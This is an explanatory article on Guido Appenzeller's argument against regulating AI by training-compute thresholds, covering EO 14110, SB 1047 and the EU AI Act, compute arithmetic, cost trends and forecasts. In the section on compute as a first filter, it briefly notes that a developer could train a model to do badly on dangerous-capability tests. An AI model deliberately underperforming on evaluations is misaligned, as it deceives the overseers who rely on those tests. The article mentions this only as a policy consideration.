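# Guido Appenzeller's critique of regulating AI by training-compute thresholds

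## The thresholds and Appenzeller's part in the dispute

A compute threshold is a rule that applies legal duties only to AI models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The best-known examples, from 2023 and 2024, are President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's Senate Bill 1047, which both set the number at 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act, which sets it at 10^25. Guido Appenzeller, an engineer who invests in AI companies for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks such thresholds are a mistake. He argues that they soon go out of date, have little to do with how dangerous a model is, and apply to startups that lawmakers meant to exempt. If there has to be a threshold, he would base it on a company's revenue.

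Lawmakers had practical reasons for counting operations. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a developer can estimate the count before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold should exempt academics and small companies. But the paper cautions that the count does not track every risk or precisely indicate how harmful a model may be.

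### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but the laws' main thresholds concern the total.

For transformers, the design behind most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate. Appenzeller co-wrote an explanation of it in a16z's *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023). A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it takes in text as tokens, which are fragments a few characters long. Processing one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error, and that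 costs about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion is 1.05 × 10^12 operations per token, and multiplying by 300 billion tokens gives a total of about 3.15 × 10^23. The article's figure is 3.14 × 10^23. The EU's threshold is about 32 times GPT-3's training compute, and the American one is about 318 times.

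The article also estimated the cost of the run. An Nvidia A100, the chip used for most AI training at the time, could perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, so a single card would have needed about 32 years. Renting many cards to share the work would have cost about $560,000 if every card ran at full efficiency, which does not happen in practice. Other estimates in the article range from $500,000 to $4.6 million. These figures cover one successful run, not the experiments and failed attempts that come before it.

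A developer knows both inputs to the formula before training starts, which is much of its appeal for a law. The formula does not specify whose operations count when one company trains a model and another trains it further, and Appenzeller emphasizes this gap.

### What the three rules required

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, who held the trained parameters and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological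 sequence data. The lower threshold is about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined other technical conditions, which the order required the Secretary to update regularly. The reporting section did not require anyone to get a licence or hold back a risky model. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, as Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* recounts.

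The EU AI Act goes further. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine providers that do not comply, and it can change the threshold. Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that, in practice, a developer over either threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies.

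SB 1047, which the California senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the most burdensome of the three, and its definition of a "covered model" changed as it moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a version that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability, so the benchmark clause would have covered smaller and smaller training runs.

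By June a cost condition had replaced that clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), another bill analysis, stressed that the duties now applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and that only new legislation could change that amount. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept both conditions. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when it began. From 2027 a state agency was to reset the number of operations every year, while the dollar figure would rise only with inflation. Because both conditions had to be met, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have fallen outside the bill as computing got cheaper. At the A100 price in a16z's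 2023 article, such a run would have cost about $178 million.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, had separate thresholds. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a "developer" with the full set of duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. The June version had only the operations threshold, and the $10 million minimum was added later.

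Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Developers would also have had to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

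The bill would have let the attorney general sue for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus damages. A startup's lawyers would view that risk very differently from a duty to file reports with the federal government. The bill passed at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing in part that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk.

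Each of the three rules gave an official body the power to change its compute threshold. JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* observes that laws of this kind often do. Because officials had this power, Appenzeller's complaint has to be that they would use it too slowly.

### What Appenzeller has said, and what his firm has said

Appenzeller came to the subject from hardware and networks. He led the Stanford team that developed version 1.0 of OpenFlow, a standard that lets software control network switches, according to ONUG's *Guido Appenzeller*, a speaker profile from a networking group. He co-founded the security company Voltage Security and the networking company Big Switch Networks, held senior technical posts at VMware and Yubico, and then became chief technology officer of Intel's Data Platforms Group, its data-centre business. a16z's *Guido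 Appenzeller*, the firm's own profile, lists his current fields as AI, infrastructure, open source technology and silicon. He knows the technology well, but he also has a stake in the outcome, because he invests in startups that train models and, by his own account, sits in their board meetings while they work out how to deal with regulation.

His relevant statements begin with the 2023 article on compute costs, a guide for founders on choosing chips and cloud providers that does not discuss regulation. Two remarks in it matter for the later dispute. One is that training a top model was expensive "but within reach of a well-funded start-up". The other is a forecast that chip performance would keep rising, but at a slower rate. In 2025 he said that AI chips were improving faster than the historical pace. He also discussed training costs in an August 2023 podcast, *The True Cost of Compute*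 (Smith and Appenzeller, 2023).

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), published on 28 May 2025, was the first argument about thresholds under Appenzeller's name. It argued for a revenue test. Matt Perault is a16z's head of AI policy. SB 1047 had failed eight months earlier and the executive order had ended four months earlier, so only the EU's rule remained of the three. The essay mentions "prior work" detailing the harms of compute thresholds but does not identify it. No earlier piece by Appenzeller on the subject has been found, nor have any posts of his from 2023 or 2024 on the order or SB 1047. The "we" in that passage may refer to the firm.

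His fullest statement is a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation with Perault. The published transcript is undated, but the two men treat California's SB 53, a disclosure law signed at the end of September 2025, as new and a New York bill as still pending, so they almost certainly spoke that autumn. Appenzeller mentions SB 1047 only once, in passing, saying that California "had a draft" that at some point used the same threshold.

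In that exchange, Appenzeller offers 10^23 operations as an example of a number that sounds enormous, Perault replies that this is the threshold in the EU AI Act, and Appenzeller agrees. The Act's threshold is actually 10^25, a hundred times higher. GPT-3 had already passed 10^23 in 2020 but fell far short of 10^25. Perault may have meant the type of rule and not the figure.

Other people at a16z made the firm's case while SB 1047 was pending. Martin Casado, a general partner, was its public face, and Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, called his campaign against the bill "a winning crusade". Another general partner, Anjney Midha, criticized the compute threshold specifically in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published that January, sets out the firm's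 general principle that law should govern what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Appenzeller has since endorsed the principle, but his colleagues made the 2024 arguments.

Perault recalls in the a16z conversation that lawmakers kept telling him their bills were not aimed at small companies, and kept asking how to exempt "Little Tech", a16z's name for startups and small technology firms. He took the question to Appenzeller, so in the essay they judge a threshold mainly by whether it separates small companies from large ones. SB 1047 set a different test, requiring the agency that updated the numbers to keep the definition focused on models posing a significant risk of critical harm. A threshold could do well on one test and badly on the other.

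Appenzeller argues that a training-compute threshold goes out of date because chips keep getting faster. He calls any figure in a statute "just a time bomb", since one day a hobbyist with a single chip will be able to train a model that exceeds it. Appenzeller and Perault add that regulators who promise to adjust the figure are unlikely to keep pace.

Appenzeller also doubts that the threshold tracks danger, an argument he makes almost entirely in the conversation. He says size is "not necessarily a good correlation for risk" and gives the example of a fairly small model that someone fine-tunes on rockets until it is good at rockets. He doubts the dangers themselves too, complaining that people who worry about AI safety offer no clear threat model, meaning an account of who would do what harm and how.

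Appenzeller also argues that a compute threshold applies to the wrong companies. He describes seven-person startups, made up mostly of people with computer science doctorates and no one with a legal background, that spend much of their funding on computing. Some, he says, have spent $100 million on training within their first year. Many others build on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and he thinks it is unclear whether the original developer's training operations should count towards their total. He thinks revenue is a better sign that a company can cope with regulation, because most companies with revenue of around half a billion dollars a year already employ lawyers and accountants, though he admits he has seen one reach that level with only tens of people.

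## Whether cheaper computing makes a fixed number obsolete

Appenzeller's case against a fixed number starts from the speed of processors. In the a16z conversation he compares Intel's first processor, which he says performed about 100,000 operations a second, with Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI developers use, which he puts at four quadrillion (4 × 10^15). Ten years earlier, he says, an AI chip performed perhaps 4 trillion, a thousandth as many. This trend is behind his "time bomb" and its hobbyist with a single chip. He thinks the rule would be useless by then, because people would ignore it or train their models abroad, and he concludes that "any threshold in 10 years will probably be meaningless."

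His essay with Perault cites a 2023 proposal from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The proposal would have required government approval for every model with more than 1 billion parameters. Two years later, widely used open-weight models had up to 670 billion parameters. Appenzeller and Perault liken the proposal to a rule for cars that exempts only those slower than a tortoise.

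This example shows less than they suggest. PauseAI's number limited the size of a model, not its training compute. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, would use about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, less than one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The limit was also low from the start, since GPT-3 already had 175 times as many parameters in 2020, so it is a poor guide to what happens to a threshold that lawmakers set close to the largest training runs of the day.

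### How long one chip would take

Two of Appenzeller's figures need correcting. Going from 100,000 operations a second to four quadrillion is a gain of 40 billion times, not the 10 million he mentions, so he understates his case. The four quadrillion is also too high for training. Clark explains in a footnote that the H100's advertised peak of 3,958 trillion applies to 8-bit arithmetic and includes a doubling for "sparsity", a shortcut that generally doesn't help in training. Without it, the peak is about 2 quadrillion at 8 bits and about 1 quadrillion at the more precise 16 bits.

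Using the 16-bit figure, the gain over a chip that managed 4 trillion operations per second is about 250-fold. Part of that gain probably comes from moving to 16-bit arithmetic from the 32-bit arithmetic that was standard on older chips. The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so a developer who switched to lower-precision arithmetic would have reached the threshold sooner. But chip designers can halve the precision only a few more times, so this part of the gain cannot continue for long.

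Chips are also idle much of the time until data arrives. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 7,900 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about 790 years to reach the European one of 10^25. A thousandfold gain would cut this to about eight years for the American threshold and nine and a half months for the European one. A 250-fold gain would cut it to about 32 years and three years.

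So even if Appenzeller's trend holds, a hobbyist in the 2030s could cross the EU's threshold with one chip, given some time, but could not cross the American one in any reasonable time. Reaching the American threshold would take about thirteen years of annual doubling, then a year of running the chip continuously. The chip is also a data-centre accelerator, which is very different from the laptop he mentions.

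### What the operations cost

For a law, the price of a training run matters more than the time one chip would take, because companies rent thousands of chips at once. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the price in early 2024. He assumed H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent efficiency, rented in bulk for $2 an hour each. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. He added 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the total to $104 million, or $10.4 million for a run of 10^25 operations. Both totals would double with 16-bit arithmetic.

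Prices have fallen since, though much more slowly than Appenzeller's thousandfold gain in speed would imply. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, it would grow about 54-fold in ten years and take about seventeen years to grow a thousandfold.

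If Clark's estimate is adjusted using Epoch's average rate of improvement, a 10^26 run would cost about $36 million in late 2026 and a 10^25 run about $3.6 million. But price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If price-performance has only doubled since Clark wrote, the 10^26 run would cost about $52 million. These are projections from what buyers pay for chips, and rental prices also depend on demand.

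If prices keep falling at the same rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $1.9 million in 2034, and 10^25 would cost about $190,000. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a university laboratory or a newly funded startup could. A weaker form of Appenzeller's warning therefore holds. Within about ten years, a rule that counted only operations would apply to organizations that nobody had in mind when it was written.

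### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms have opposite effects on a compute threshold, though critics of thresholds often mention them together. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, so the rule covers more models than lawmakers intended. More efficient algorithms let developers build a capable model without crossing the threshold, so the rule misses some models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

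Appenzeller's colleague Anjney Midha conflated the effects of better algorithms and cheaper computing while SB 1047 was before the legislature. In the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued that both trends would soon let models using far fewer than 10^26 operations match the best models of the day, and concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". But a model that needs far fewer than 10^26 operations is below the threshold, however capable it is. His conclusion would have followed from the April version of the bill, which had a benchmark clause, but lawmakers had dropped that clause by the time a16z published the interview in June.

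The interviewer was also mistaken when he said that Apple's Macintosh G4 of the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The G4 did exceed an American export limit, but that limit applied to a computer's speed, while the bill's threshold applies to the total operations used in training. At roughly a billion operations a second, a G4 would have needed about three billion years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

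Appenzeller has also published a much-noticed figure for the falling price of using AI models, which is easy to mistake for evidence about the cost of training them. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracks the price of the cheapest model available each month that reached a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model did it for $0.06, a thousandfold drop, or about tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price had fallen by a factor of about 62. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers can train models on the test itself, which would exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

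Several of the causes he lists do not affect training compute. Competition between companies that host open-weight models cuts their profit margins, and lower precision makes a finished model cheaper to run. Developers also now train small models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text needs the same training compute, but each token it produces costs a tenth as much. He also lists better training methods, which do affect training compute, but the tenfold figure combines their effect with that of the other causes. It therefore does not measure how quickly a 10^26-operation training run is getting cheaper, or how quickly developers are learning to do without one.

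### How many models cross the thresholds

If the time-bomb argument is right, the number of covered models should climb steeply. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it, later 30 percent, would go into training models for release. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only each year's new models.

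| End of year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. Their totals are not counts of regulated models, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and some companies that modify an existing model may also come under the rules. Their intervals contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the forecast to those years.

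Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

Actual counts exist only up to about the middle of 2025. By then Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25, already more than the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Twelve developers trained them. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the rest came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Aramco and the Chinese developers ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose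 estimate Epoch calls speculative. Another 22 models might have been above 10^25.

Many of these numbers are rough estimates. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred training compute from test scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. A regulator can demand the real figure from the developer, but an outsider checking whether the rule covers the right companies has to work with such estimates.

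The list includes no hobbyists or academic groups. Mistral and Inflection are the most like the companies Appenzeller worries about, and their models are close to the EU's threshold. Inflection reported almost exactly 10^25 for Inflection-2, and Epoch estimates 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large. In 2024, Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, and he guessed that Mistral would be one of them. He reasoned that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, but very few had spent $100 million.

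The counts are also rising mainly because developers are spending more on training, which is not the reason Appenzeller gives. According to Epoch's trends page, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing. At this pace, the compute used to train leading models grows tenfold every seventeen months, so a fixed number stops singling out the largest models long before anyone can reach it cheaply.

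As one remedy, a regulator could reset the threshold at the start of each quarter to a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. The last column of the table shows that the median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year, because the threshold rises with the leading models.

Whether a moving threshold is an improvement depends on its purpose, as Kumar and Manning point out. If lawmakers want to single out the few developers at the front, a moving threshold suits that purpose, because a fixed one will soon cover other developers too. If they believe that models become dangerous at some absolute level of compute, a moving threshold would exempt models that are just as dangerous as before, merely because someone else had trained a bigger one. On that view, a cheap 10^26 model ought to be covered, and the growing number of covered models is the intended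 result. Appenzeller rejects this when he says that nobody should want to regulate a model trained on a laptop, but to support his position he needs an argument about danger as well as chip speeds.

### Price floors and updates

Appenzeller does not discuss SB 1047's $100 million condition, which addressed the hobbyist problem because no one with a single chip would ever have come under the bill. On Clark's assumptions, before his allowance for failures, a 10^26 run would have fallen outside the bill once the average price of renting an H100 dropped below about $2.88 an hour. His bulk price of $2 was already lower, although the bill used average cloud prices, which may have been higher. After ten years of price-performance growth at Epoch's rate, a developer would have needed nearly 10^28 operations to spend $100 million.

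The a16z interviewer asked Midha whether the dollar amount made the compute threshold obsolete. Midha said yes, but that the amendment had the same basic flaws. He asked whether the cost included researchers' salaries, data, earlier training runs or the price of a base model. The final bill settled part of this by counting the cost of computing at average cloud prices and not salaries. His questions don't show that a dollar figure would go out of date as a count of operations does.

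Appenzeller concedes that dollar figures age slowly. Asked how California's revenue threshold would look in ten years, he answered that inflation causes "the same problem" but "much, much slower". Inflation would also erode a cost threshold slowly, and SB 1047's would have risen to match it. His objections to cost thresholds are instead about who bears the cost of a model that several companies helped to train. Rising budgets do weaken a dollar threshold over time. The cost of leading runs is growing 3.5-fold a year, so $100 million will soon no longer single out the biggest spenders.

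The other defence is to let officials change the number. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that a regulator could keep up, since AI moves fast even by the technology industry's standards. The European record so far supports them. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the experts who had helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked for a higher threshold. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, mentions that the code's chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

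France and Germany were also pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation, and it planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

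The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for the largest general-purpose models continued as planned, according to the National Law Review. There is no sign that the EU has changed its compute threshold since. California never used its own mechanism for changing the threshold because Newsom vetoed the bill.

The Commission had the legal power to raise the threshold, and both experts and governments were asking it to act, so the delay in Brussels had little to do with technical difficulty. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. A low threshold also appeals to a cautious regulator. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that 10^25 covered all the leading models of the time. The proposed move to 10^26 would have made up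 for only about seventeen months of growth in frontier training compute. Updates that each need a new political decision will probably always lag, whereas a dollar floor or a threshold tied to the largest model adjusts without one.

In the a16z conversation, Perault objects to a compute threshold even if lawmakers revise the definition as fast as the technology changes. a16z wants startups to compete at the frontier, and an up-to-date threshold would cover them as soon as they got there.

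## Whether training compute tracks danger

Even a threshold that kept pace with the technology could single out the wrong models. In the a16z conversation, Appenzeller says he has "a hard time making a correlation between large and safety". He argues that a model has to be large to cover every subject in depth, but a small one, like his rocket model, can cover a narrow subject in depth. He doubts that anyone can name a threat for which a large model is clearly worse than a small specialist.

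The rocket model is hypothetical, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a real case involving MegaSyn, an AI tool for designing drug molecules. Researchers changed its goal from avoiding toxicity to searching for it, and in less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules. These included known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic.

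Governor Newsom used the same argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He asked whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

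*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) sets out the technical case in more depth. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI developer Cohere, points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores of models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

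Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. So although Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, it took only about five times as much compute by the usual formula. Llama-3 8B was still the better model.

Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and to methods that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model use tools or search for documents. She cites estimates that some of these methods improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Compute thresholds also don't account for safety training, so two models trained with the same number of operations fall under the same rule even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

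The executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, shows how hard it is to choose a number. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no sign that it was decidedly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Hooker thinks small models are becoming riskier, and she recommends a threshold that adjusts to each year's models, combined with an index of several measures. Appenzeller instead wants lawmakers not to regulate the development of models.

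### Counting a model made from other models

Appenzeller also argues that nobody can say how much compute went into a model that several companies helped to make. His example is a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model on legal texts. The startup knows how much compute its fine-tuning used, but the original developer may not have published its own total. That developer may not know the total either, because it started from someone else's model or used training data that another model generated. He compares the problem to working out a budget for Linux, the free operating system that thousands of companies helped to write.

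Appenzeller and Perault use a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, as an example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made it by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek first turned its own model V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which writes out its steps before answering. It then used about a million of R1's written-out solutions, called traces, to fine-tune a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Appenzeller and Perault put the cost of the last step at under $1,000 and the cost of all the research behind the model at close to $1 billion.

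The essay does not give an operation count, but the formula puts the last step at roughly 4.2 × 10^20 operations if each trace was 1,000 tokens long. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the step would cost about $580, which fits the essay's figure. Meta trained the Llama base on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

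| What the count includes | Total operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The last fine-tuning step | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| The same, plus the Llama base | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| The same, plus the DeepSeek-V3 teacher | 9.6 × 10^24 | 96% |

Longer traces would barely change the two larger totals. But the last total leaves out the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that turned V3 into R1. If that took more than about 4 × 10^23 operations, the full count would exceed the EU threshold. Appenzeller is right that the answer depends almost entirely on what a regulator counts.

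The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, less than two months after the essay, set out which compute counts. A developer that builds on existing parameters must include the compute used to train them, as well as any compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. It need not include the compute used to train the teacher model in a distillation. Under these rules, the model's total includes the compute for the Llama base but not for V3, and comes to about 6.3 × 10^24. That is below the threshold even with the 30 percent error that the guidelines allow.

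According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the Llama base, a third is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly 5,000 times as many as the last step used. Appenzeller's legal startup would almost certainly be exempt.

He complains that a startup cannot calculate total compute when the base model's figure is secret. The guidelines also let a company that cannot know or estimate that figure use fixed thresholds instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They were already public when Appenzeller and Perault recorded their conversation, but neither man mentions them.

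Because the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher, a company can train a very large model and distill it into a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Appenzeller expects large companies to use workarounds like this. He suggests they could also have a firm abroad train an open-weight model, then build on it and say they don't know how much compute its training used.

### Compute as a first filter

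Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can protect itself.

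They therefore want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter. It would identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full assessment only after finding that the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

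Training compute has an advantage as a filter, which has to be inexpensive and available early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to protect the model against theft while it trains. Tests of ability are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they can't be run until the model exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that scores can change with the wording of a prompt, that no standard method exists, and that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, whereas cutting training compute to stay under a threshold would usually make the model worse at everything, unless the developer also had better methods.

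Defenders also say that outsiders can verify a model's training compute, for example from the chip-hours that cloud companies bill. So far this is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them relied on what developers reported and had no independent technical way to check it.

This reply doesn't answer Appenzeller's point about small specialized models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave them partly to other laws. They are unsure about special thresholds for biology, because data quality matters more there and the tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold would cover many people. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 wouldn't solve the problem either, because it covers only general-purpose models whose capabilities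 or impact match those of the most advanced ones, and a tool that only designs molecules is not a general-purpose model. This gap is a reason to write rules for such tools, but it doesn't show that the largest models need less scrutiny.

His point about harmless models above the threshold is weaker, and how much weaker depends on what the law requires of their developers. Under the executive order, the developer of a harmless model would have had to file reports. Under the EU's rules, a provider can seek relief from its duties by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. This is not easy, because the provider has to supply the evidence and keep meeting the duties while the Commission decides. It also cannot avoid the duties by citing its safeguards.

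SB 1047 would have burdened such a developer much more, because its safeguards and yearly audits applied to every covered model. The bill counted operations to decide who had to assess a model's risk, and its ban on release depended on that assessment, so Newsom's choice between counting operations and evaluating risks was partly a false one. Heim and Koessler hold that a cruder measure should carry lighter duties. By that standard, the executive order is the easiest of the three rules to defend and SB 1047 is the hardest.

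### Computation after training

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of general data. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that recounting for every modified version would burden developers for little gain. They also doubted that improvements after pre-training would make a model as capable as one several generations newer.

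Reasoning models have made both judgements less reliable. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, did better on hard mathematics problems when it used more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs to produce its answers, on each one. Training thresholds don't count the inference compute used when customers run a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, might therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 if it ran with 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

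Ord notes that with many methods, extra computation at inference eventually stops helping, although developers were quickly raising that limit. The gains are largest where a model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. Adding inference to the legal count would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of inference, but admits that it would complicate the rule.

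Some of the new computation still takes place in training, where a regulator can count it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched the phrase "cumulative compute". The Commission then interpreted the phrase broadly in its guidelines. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning compute, because reinforcement learning directly changes the model's parameters.

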